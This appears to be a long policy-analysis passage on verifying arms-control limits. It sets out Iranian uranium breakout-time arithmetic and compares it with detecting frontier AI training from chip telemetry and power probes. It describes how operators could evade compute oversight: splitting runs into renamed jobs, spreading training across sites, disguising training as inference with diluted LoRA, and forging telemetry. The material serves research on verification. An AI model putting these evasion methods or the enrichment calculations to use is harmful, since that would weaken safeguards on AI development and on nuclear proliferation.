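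The interviewees were more interested in new kinds of reactor, especially those with liquid fuel that inspectors cannot count. Some also saw a use for detectors in future agreements between a few countries, for instance to confirm that a plutonium-production reactor had stayed off. A detector outside the building would reveal less about the site than frequent visits would. Negotiators would still want it as close as possible, because at 100 m it would receive a sixteenth of the signal it would at 25 m, with about the same background.

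Even a perfect antineutrino detector could not detect enrichment at Natanz or Fordow, because enriching uranium does not produce antineutrinos. It also could not track plutonium leaving a reprocessing plant, because the antineutrinos from spent fuel come from fission products, which the plant separates from the plutonium. An outside sensor can distinguish two activities only if they affect its signal differently. A power meter at a data center, for example, can help identify training only if training draws power differently from other work.

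## Calculating breakout time for uranium enrichment

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. For enrichment plants, governments judge this by breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to break the rules at its known facilities, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, describes breakout as a dash in which the state works as fast as it can without trying to hide it.

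The basic calculation is

breakout time = (work still needed / installed capacity) + time to repipe and fill the cascades,

with the work in SWU and the capacity in SWU per year.

### Starting from natural uranium

In the earlier example, one significant quantity at 90% took 5,364 SWU. If each of the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed by the 2015 nuclear deal does 0.9 SWU a year, together they do 4,554, and the enrichment takes

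5,364 / 4,554 ≈ 1.18 years,

or about 14 months.

Published estimates are similar. The Washington Institute, a US research group, calculated that 9,000 IR-1s would need six to seven months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months for the same number, which scales to about 12 months for 5,060 machines. Most of the difference arises because the Washington Institute used a rounder figure of 5,000 SWU for the work and assumed 1 SWU per machine.

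Breakout time depends heavily on how well the centrifuges perform. Glaser calculated that a machine of the IR-1's type could do 2.5 SWU a year, which would cut the 14 months to five. In practice, Iran's IR-1s had averaged between 0.75 and 1. Outsiders knew this from years of IAEA reports, and the United States reportedly ran its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Outsiders had much less information about Iran's newer models.

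### Starting from uranium at 60%

Finishing the job from 60% took 114 SWU in the earlier table, which assumed that the operator recovered nearly all the uranium-235. An operator in a hurry could leave more of it in the tails. With tails at 20%, each kilogram of product needs 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of tails. For 27.8 kg of product, the work is

27.8 × (1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 62 SWU.

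One cascade of 170 IR-6 centrifuges, each producing 5 SWU a year, has a capacity of 850 SWU a year, so it would need about 27 days.

In 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could make enough enriched uranium for a weapon in 12 days, using three or four advanced cascades and 40 kg of uranium at 60%, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). If one cascade would take 27 days, three or four would take seven to nine days, not counting setup. The 40 kg at 60% contains only 24 kg of uranium-235, so the Institute must have assumed a bomb with slightly less than a significant quantity.

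The table shows how the answer changes with the stock, the machines and the tails. It leaves out the time for repiping and filling.

| Starting material | Tails | Centrifuges | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU | 5,364 SWU | 14 months |
| Natural uranium | 0.4% | 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU | 4,738 SWU | 12.5 months |
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,060 IR-1s at 2.5 SWU | 5,364 SWU | 5 months |
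| Natural uranium plus 202.8 kg at 3.67% | 0.3% | 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU | 4,420 SWU | 11.6 months |
| 839 kg at 3.67% | 0.711% | 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU | 1,458 SWU | 3.8 months |
| 42 kg at 60% | 0.711% | 170 IR-6s at 5 SWU | 114 SWU | 49 days |
| 49 kg at 60% | 20% | 170 IR-6s at 5 SWU | 62 SWU | 27 days |
| 70 kg at 60% | 40% | 170 IR-6s at 5 SWU | 47 SWU | 20 days |

Richer tails save time but use up more uranium. A state with plenty of enriched uranium can afford the waste.

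### Repiping and filling the cascades

These times assume that centrifuges work equally well at any enrichment level. But a cascade laid out for reactor fuel has stages of the wrong size for making bomb material, so gas of different enrichment levels mixes inside it and undoes some of the separation. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modeled a cascade that did 50,000 SWU a year on natural uranium but only 28,700 when enriching uranium from about 34% to 94%. If an IR-6 cascade lost the same share of its capacity, the 27 days would become about 47.

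Filling the cascade with gas adds little to the breakout time. Each centrifuge in the model holds about 20 g of uranium, including the gas in its pipes, so a cascade of 1,000 machines holds about 20 kg. The cascade normally takes in roughly 200 kg a day, so it would fill within hours, though the enrichment level would take longer to settle. Goldston and colleagues expected the operator to spend much more time changing the pipes between cascades and installing new points for feeding and collecting gas.

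The modeled operator also set the tails aside instead of recycling them. Overall, the modeled plant made weapons-grade uranium about half as fast as the simple division suggests, and got about a sixth as much from a given stock of 5% enriched uranium. A large commercial plant, far larger than Iran's, could still make 13 significant quantities in three days of enrichment, starting with a month's output of reactor-grade uranium.

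### How the nuclear deal reached one year

The deal's text does not mention breakout time, but US negotiators designed its limits to keep that time at one year or more. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official at the time, said the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024).

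The negotiators could reach a breakout time of one year by limiting centrifuges, enriched uranium or both. Limiting the uranium helps because low enriched uranium is "stored enrichment work", a description quoted by FPRI (2015), a US foreign policy institute. According to FPRI, the United States initially proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s. With 839 kg of uranium at 3.67% in storage, 1,500 machines would need about 13 months to make enough material for a bomb, but 5,060 would need less than four. Cutting the stock to the permitted 202.8 kg raises the time for 5,060 machines to 11.6 months, and repiping brings the total to about a year. The smaller stock therefore allowed more than three times as many centrifuges as the United States had first proposed.

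Critics objected that Iran could reinstall the thousands of centrifuges it was allowed to keep in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that installing and balancing them takes time and would be hard to hide. Iran had installed about 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year, but it had never installed 13,000 that quickly.

A simplified model by the blog strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*, includes some reinstallation. It starts with 5,000 SWU a year and the permitted stock, and adds two cascades of IR-1s each month. Iran has enough uranium at 3.67% after seven months and enriches it to 90% in just under two more, and time for repiping brings the total closer to a year. (The model counts all 300 kg of the permitted uranium hexafluoride as uranium, although about a third of its mass is fluorine, so its answer is slightly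 short.)

The one-year breakout time under the Iran nuclear deal was temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* reports that President Obama acknowledged advanced centrifuges would have shrunk breakout time "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15 of the deal.

### How the estimates fell

After Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, every input to the calculation changed in a way that shortened breakout time. By June 2020, Iran had more low enriched uranium and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association reported estimates of three to six months. In 2021, Albright and Burkhard estimated about one month in *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances*. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran might need as little as a week. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate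 was "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

We can check that last estimate against Iran's capacity at Fordow, where it was running seven IR-6 cascades that month, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. At 850 SWU a year each, the cascades could have done the 62 SWU in about four days, or about a week with the losses that Goldston and colleagues modeled.

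In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued that Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60% to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) also noted that 60% uranium can be used in a weapon. The usual breakout estimate therefore depends on a choice to count uranium as bomb material only once it reaches 90%. A bomb made with 60% uranium would need more material, which might make it too large for some missiles, but a crude device would not have to fit on a missile.

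Returning to the deal's old limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* estimated 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran kept its advanced centrifuges in storage. In the *Coming Up Short* model, Iran installs six cascades of more powerful centrifuges a month, as it did in 2025. It would need six or seven months even if it started with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium. This assumes that Iran still has the centrifuges or can make them quickly.

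### Why nobody can give a good estimate for Iran now

Since the strikes of June 2025, outsiders have not known how much enrichment work Iran still needs to do or how much capacity it has to do it, because the IAEA has lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% and its centrifuge production. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security concluded the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the known plants.

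If Iran can reach 49 kg of the uranium and has one working IR-6 cascade, breakout would take about four weeks by this calculation, plus setup time. If it has no working cascade, it must first build one, and how long that takes depends on workshops that inspectors have not seen. The Congressional Research Service calls the status of the program unclear. It also reports that US and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, which the IAEA cannot check.

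### Objections to the measure

After enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core and build a system of explosives to compress it. US intelligence estimated in 2015 that these steps would take about a year, and a State Department official gave the same figure in 2022. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "several months" in 2023. Iran could do much of this work while it was enriching, so when breakout time fell from a year to a week, the time to a finished weapon did not fall by the same amount. However, weapons work needs no large plant and is easier to hide than enrichment. Once the uranium has left a known site, governments may not know where to intervene.

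A state might also prefer to enrich in secret. The US government long considered this more likely than breakout at Iran's declared plants, though the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether it still does. The one-year figure did not cover secret plants. Corey Hinderstein, a former US nuclear security official, argued in 2020 that a secret effort would take longer than breakout. That was a good argument when Iran had little enriched uranium, but starting from enriched stock makes a secret effort much faster. One hidden cascade of 170 IR-6s would need more than six years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only 27 days from a stolen stock enriched to 60%.

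The threat of a secret plant also affects whether to destroy spare centrifuges. Brookings opposed destroying Iran's because Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements, and inspectors would have found it harder to spot centrifuges meant for a secret plant among the legitimate ones.

Breakout estimates can mislead readers who mistake a worst case for a forecast. A former US official, quoted by Slate (2014), said the experts usually assume that Iran "gets everything right the first time around". The International Crisis Group points out that experts using the same data disagree about centrifuge efficiency and how long it takes to reconfigure cascades. A worst case is a sensible basis for planning inspections, but a poor guide to how long a real attempt would take.

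A state is also unlikely to risk war for one bomb. The political scientist Jim Walsh argued in *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) that defining breakout by a single weapon makes little practical sense, since Iran might use the material in its first test. Under the deal's limits, enriching enough uranium for a second bomb would have taken roughly another year. This objection was much weaker by June 2025, when Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine significant quantities with 20% tails. Fordow's seven IR-6 cascades could have enriched it all in about five weeks, or two months with the modeled losses.

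Defenders of breakout time as a measure accept that it does not reveal intent. Iran's breakout time fell in 2019 and 2020 while US officials still saw no Iranian decision to build a bomb. Defenders use the measure to judge how long other governments would have to react. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, described the aim as preventing Iran from breaking out in less time than the world would need to intervene.

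### Leaving enough time to respond

A breakout estimate therefore has to be compared with two other times:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could have taken a month to notice a violation and governments would still have had about 11 months for diplomacy, sanctions or military action. When estimated breakout time had fallen to ten days, inspectors were visiting about once a week, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*. Iran might then have finished a breakout between visits, or left governments only a few days to act. Discovering the changed piping at Fordow in January 2023 took five days, which would have been most or all of a breakout lasting less than a week.

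An operator can also delay detection. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) warned that Iran could do most of the enrichment at Fordow while keeping inspectors out on the pretext of an emergency. Goldston and colleagues describe an operator who reports that part of a plant is closed for maintenance and repipes it. They suggest electronic seals on the connections the operator would need, and sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks. Either could alert inspectors during repiping, before the plant has produced any weapons-grade uranium.

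Better monitoring can partly compensate for a shorter breakout time, but only if governments are willing to act on the results. If they wait for an inspector to confirm an alarm and a laboratory to analyze samples, a one-week breakout will be over before they decide how to respond. A faulty sensor could start a crisis if they act on the alarm alone, so Goldston and colleagues want instruments with extremely low false alarm rates.

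## How frontier training differs from other work on the same chips

An inspector with a gamma detector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. No equivalent instrument exists for distinguishing training from inference on an AI chip, because both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. They differ in the order of those operations and in how much data the chips move, and most proposals for telling them apart rely on these differences.

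### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a model with 200 billion weights on batches of 20 million tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The forward pass, which predicts the tokens, takes about two operations per weight for every token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works back from the errors to compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the chips have to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights.

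With N weights and T tokens, one step therefore takes about

6NT = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish it in six seconds.

The operator usually splits the chips into groups. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. The groups then exchange and average their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. At two bytes per number, one gradient in this example is 400 gigabytes. The chips then use the average to update the weights. A 90-day run would repeat this cycle about 1.3 million times.

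### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2NT operations. It has two phases, which *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls prefill and decode.

During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Each time a chip fetches a weight from memory, it can use that weight for every token in the prompt, so it spends most of its time calculating, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

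During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. The chips must fetch the weights from memory again for each token. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second but fetch only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so it can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Writing an answer for a single user takes two operations for each two-byte weight, or one per byte, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

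Operators reduce this waste by generating answers for many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. About 300 simultaneous users would balance the two limits in this simple calculation. In practice, the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, so memory bandwidth often remains the bottleneck.

### Signals that could separate the two

The table compares a large run of ordinary training on text with a service that answers users' questions.

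| Signal | Large training run | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The same cycle every few seconds, for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between machines | All copies of the model exchange gradients at every step | Copies work independently |
| Memory | About 16 bytes per weight, with the weights changing at every step | About 2 bytes per weight, unchanging, plus users' conversations |
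| Duration | Weeks or months, then it ends | Indefinite |
| Chips on one job | Often tens of thousands | Sometimes a single server for each copy |
| Traffic to outside users | Little | Constant |

Training needs more memory than inference because the chips also store the gradient, a more precise copy of the weights, and two running averages that help set the size of each update. A large model can be too big for one chip even during inference, so heavy traffic within a small group of chips is not suspicious. Traffic among hundreds of such groups is a better sign of training.

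User demand produces a daily pattern. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) cites research that found peak demand was three times the off-peak level for chatbots and more than 30 times the overnight minimum for coding assistants. Scientific computing is easier to recognize because most of it uses more precise numbers than AI does.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected frontier training to stand out by its chip count, steady chip use, communication patterns and limited internet contact. They estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization (the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves). At the rated speed given above, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so roughly 38,000 would be enough for a 10²⁶ run.

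These signals are clearest in a building used only to train one model. Nowicka reports that most large clusters run training and inference on the same hardware, and that only a few frontier developers operate dedicated training sites. An inspector at a mixed cluster would first have to find out which chips were working together.

### Reinforcement learning is part training and part inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pre-training, in which developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data, and post-training, in which they refine the result. The signals in the table fit pre-training best and are a much poorer fit for reinforcement learning, a post-training method in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task.

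The model might attempt each math problem in a set several times. Software scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful ones more likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts. Developers call these attempts rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chips generate them with the same software that serves customers. The paper cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In its own tests, they took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer answers.

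Generating rollouts takes a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2NT operations for generating the rollouts and 6NT for training on them, so generation is a quarter of the total. If it takes 70% of the time, the chips do arithmetic about a seventh as fast during generation as during training. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes this to memory bandwidth, which is also the bottleneck in ordinary decoding. An inspector who checked the chips at random moments would mostly find them doing inference, even though most of the operations were for training.

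Reinforcement learning also runs in longer cycles. *SortedRL* reports that one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for an advanced reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Some systems start new rollouts before the last update has finished, which makes the cycle harder to see. The chips that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients and only need a new copy of the weights after each update. For the 200-billion-weight model, that could mean receiving 400 gigabytes every 15 minutes, whereas in pre-training each group shares that much every six seconds. A model learning to use software tools may also communicate with other computers throughout its training, so outside traffic is a weaker sign of ordinary service.

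Reinforcement learning still differs in some ways from serving customers. The model's weights keep changing, and its answers go back into training. In systems that wait for every rollout to finish, chips that finish short answers sit idle until the longest one is done. An inspector could look for these signs, but would need to see the work in much more detail than a chip count or a total of operations provides.

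This matters more because reinforcement learning is sometimes a large part of training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the programming-tools company Cursor, reports that post-training used more computation than the base model's pre-training. For a later version, Cursor says that 85% of the computation went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are Cursor's own figures, but they show how a developer could do most of the computation for a new model without any pre-training of the kind described in the table.

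### Experiments, fine-tuning and synthetic data

Chips that are clearly being used for training are usually not training the next flagship model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

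Training a small experimental model involves the same forward pass, backward pass and exchange of gradients as a frontier run. So does fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning the 200-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of a company's documents would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a hundred of the chips in the earlier example could finish in 50 minutes. The 90-day run takes about 260,000 times as much computation, but an inspector who watched a few steps of each might see no difference except the number of chips.

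Synthetic data causes the opposite problem. A developer has one model write text and then trains another on it, and the writing is entirely inference. Generating a trillion tokens with the 200-billion-weight model would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, with no backward pass and no exchange of gradients. Inference that serves no customers might look suspicious, but Nowicka notes that operators also run large offline inference jobs for ordinary purposes, such as generating recommendations.

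### Training across several sites

A developer can also split a training run across data centers. Nowicka, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that synchronizing every chip works best when the sites are no more than about 100 km apart. Over longer distances, developers have to synchronize the updates less strictly.

One way to do this is for each site to train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites in the example exchanged 400 gigabytes every 500 steps, or once every 50 minutes, they would average only about one gigabit a second. The copies would diverge between exchanges, so the model might learn less from the same amount of computation, but a government trying to hide a run might accept that loss.

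Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Eight such sites would have enough H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They also point out that developers have little reason to scatter their work like this while large runs are legal. Today's concentration of training in a few huge buildings is therefore poor evidence of what a state would do under a ban.

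Inspectors would have plenty of places to look besides the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Why size fails when the state is the operator

A small experiment and a frontier run can look alike from one step to the next, so the obvious way to tell them apart is to measure the size of each job. To do that, someone must decide where one job ends and another begins.

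A developer could try to stay below a computation threshold by dividing a training run among cloud companies. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals split a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid reporting rules. They think this would be hard for a developer, because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were just above the largest existing models, the developer would have to use more than ten providers with enough chips without attracting attention at any of them.

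That argument depends on the cloud companies being independent. Their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the customer can't easily change them. A state that runs its own data centers keeps these records itself. It could save the weights after 10²⁴ FLOP, close the job and start another from the saved weights under a different project name. One hundred such jobs would produce a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but each would be recorded as only 1% of that. On 38,000 H100s, each job would last about 22 hours and could look like an experiment. Heim and colleagues recognize that checks are weaker when the developer and operator are the same, and suggest direct inspections or protection for whistleblowers.

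Total capacity still limits what a cluster can train, even if its operator gives jobs false names. At 34% utilization, 1,000 H100s would need more than nine years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could ignore a cluster of that size if they could confirm that it was not working with other sites. A million H100s could reach the same total in about three and a half days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 38,000 needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would be about 2% of that capacity. OpenAI's computing that year was split roughly evenly between research and inference. An inspector who knew only the size of such a fleet could infer almost nothing about whether it had trained a particular model.

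### Where a rule could draw the line

Lawmakers have used two thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Crossing either threshold brought extra duties rather than a ban, and regulators relied largely on companies to report their own figures.

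Even an honest company may struggle to calculate how much computation it used. One method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and their utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, uses this method, which comes from the EU's guidelines. It estimates utilization for the large model from training runs on a smaller one, and gives 35.0 ± 16.5% for the first stage of reinforcement learning. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom. The company also used 32 extra chips to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning and counted them separately, but another developer might have left them out.

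Regulators also have to decide which computation counts toward a model's training total. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. That closes some loopholes, but an inspector would need to trace which inference jobs produced the training data. When a company builds on someone else's open model, as Cursor did, the inspector would also need to know how much computation was used to train the original.

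Total training computation may be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower total to OpenAI's focus on post-training. *How well does RL scale* argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that more future progress will come from spending computation on inference. If so, a rule that covered only training would miss a growing source of model capability.

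A treaty could instead limit the total training an operator does in a year. Splitting a run into small jobs would not evade that limit. But a limit generous enough for normal research would leave a lot of room for cheating. If final runs take about a tenth of a company's research computing, the company could do a much larger run within its usual total by cutting back on experiments.

Regulators could also set limits on hardware, which are easier to check but less closely tied to what the chips are used for. The US order also required owners to report clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips and cables, much as they compare an enrichment plant with its plans. But 38,000 H100s, far below that threshold, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. A lower limit would catch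 them, along with many clusters that only serve customers.

### No equivalent of the isotope ratio

The 20% boundary between low and highly enriched uranium is also a legal choice, and negotiators could have picked 15% or 25%. But wherever they drew the line, inspectors could sample the gas and find out which side it was on. The result would not depend on who owned the plant, what the operator called the product or how many cascades had made it.

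Changes in the weights are the closest thing to a physical marker of training. Heim and colleagues suggest that monitors might one day detect chips writing new weights to memory, although they considered this impossible with the tools available in 2024. An operator would find it hard to train efficiently without writing new weights. Such a monitor could help distinguish training from inference, but it would also detect fine-tuning, small experiments and the update phase of reinforcement learning.

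"Frontier training" is a legal category that covers only some of the arithmetic these chips do. An inspector can learn from a single particle of uranium that a plant enriched gas to 60%, but can't learn the total size of a training run from one of its steps. The millionth step of a frontier run uses the same operations as the first, and either could be part of a much smaller job. To show that a model's training stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector would have to know where its initial weights came from and account for every later job that changed them.

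## Identifying training from telemetry and power draw

A verifier has to know which jobs were training before it can add up the jobs that changed a model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies could often identify training jobs from data they already hold, without reading a customer's code. Four studies from 2026 tested how well software can recognize training from a chip's readings or its electricity supply, including when someone tries to disguise the training.

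### What a cloud company can see

Besides billing records, cloud companies collect data on power use and traffic between machines to keep their services running. Some also record how busy each chip is. In interviews with six providers, Heim and colleagues found that companies often already collected this kind of data.

Under this proposal, a company would first rule out customers with too few chips to train a frontier model, leaving only a few. It would ask the others what they were running and compare their answers with its data. It could use simple thresholds for signals such as chip count and duration, or software trained on known workloads. Staff would investigate unclear cases.

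Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 lawful jobs, the company using it would have 50 false reports to resolve. Researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work would vary more.

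The proposal also depends on the cloud company being honest. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company with close financial ties to a developer has unusually strong incentives to help the developer file false reports. They suggest that regulators could make the cloud company's operating license or access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

Those penalties have little effect when the government is the developer, because it can keep the records itself or order a cloud company to change them. Governments already have a lot of leverage over these companies. Heim and colleagues note that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist intelligence work when told to, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A verifier from another country therefore needs readings that the operator cannot alter.

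### Reading the chip's own counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent to and received from the host computer. None of these readings reveals the model's weights or the training data.

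Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

Their detector divides the readings into 30-second windows and describes each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the window. Each of the 400 trees applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers to reach a classification, and the forest combines the results by vote. The software derives the tests from examples that the researchers have labeled.

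The detector was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

A simpler test, based on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, would have failed. Of the 286 kinds of non-training work that Rahman and Tajdari tried, 101 fell within the range for training. This fits the fact that prefill, unlike the other phase of inference, keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy much as training does. The detector therefore has to measure how the readings change over time.

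In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector on the results. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the detector caught every run that used it. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the detector's training data and measured how often it detected that family. Detection averaged 92.2% across all 20 families.

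Detection was worst, at 43%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the detector and mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. This failure is less alarming than it may appear, because LoRA can adapt an existing model with little compute but is a poor substitute for a frontier run. Detection was at least 99.6% for disguised training spread over several chips, but the largest test used eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

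Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics makes training easier to detect, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. But a verifier can use that ratio directly only if it knows how many tokens the chips processed, because an operator could use the same energy by serving three times as many tokens to customers.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud customer is trying to deceive the cloud company, because the customer controls only its own programs. But a state operator controls the software that reports the counters, so it could invent the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work, and no improvement to the detector would help. Rahman and Tajdari accept that the chips would need tamper-resistant readings, a secure way to send them and protection against someone replacing the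 monitoring software.

They also found that measuring electricity outside the chip can reveal signs of disguise that the chip's own counters do not register. On one desktop computer, they compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, so it drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work.

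### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that would belong to the verifier. They clamped a probe around the cables supplying power to one Nvidia H200 chip to measure the magnetic field, which changes with the current. They sampled the probe's signal ten million times a second in five-second recordings.

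They made 930 recordings of ordinary work. These covered 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest first decided whether a recording showed AI work and then whether that work was training or inference. It gave the right answer for 97% of recordings, including models it had not seen before. (Calling every recording "training" would have scored 55%.)

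The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The update depends mostly on memory speed, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the chip draws less current.

A slower probe would work too, since almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. The length of the recording may matter more. They made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, but each step took six seconds in the earlier example of a 200-billion-weight model, so some five-second recordings of that run would miss the update entirely.

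Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded training under four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the models for which they report the slowdown. When they tested the detector on a disguise absent from its own training data, it caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, with 48% to 88% caught, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold to cause no false alarms on their own recordings of ordinary work, so the lack of false alarms on those recordings is weak evidence of how the rule would perform elsewhere.

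An operator cannot forge the probe's readings through software, but the verifier needs physical access to install the probe and must then protect it from tampering. Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days takes 38,000 H100s, which would require 38,000 probes at one per chip.

### Recognizing training or recognizing declared work

Both of these detectors are classifiers that learn to recognize training from examples of permitted and forbidden work, which the verifier can run on its own chips. But the classifier may not work on the operator's chips, and the operator may find a new way to disguise training.

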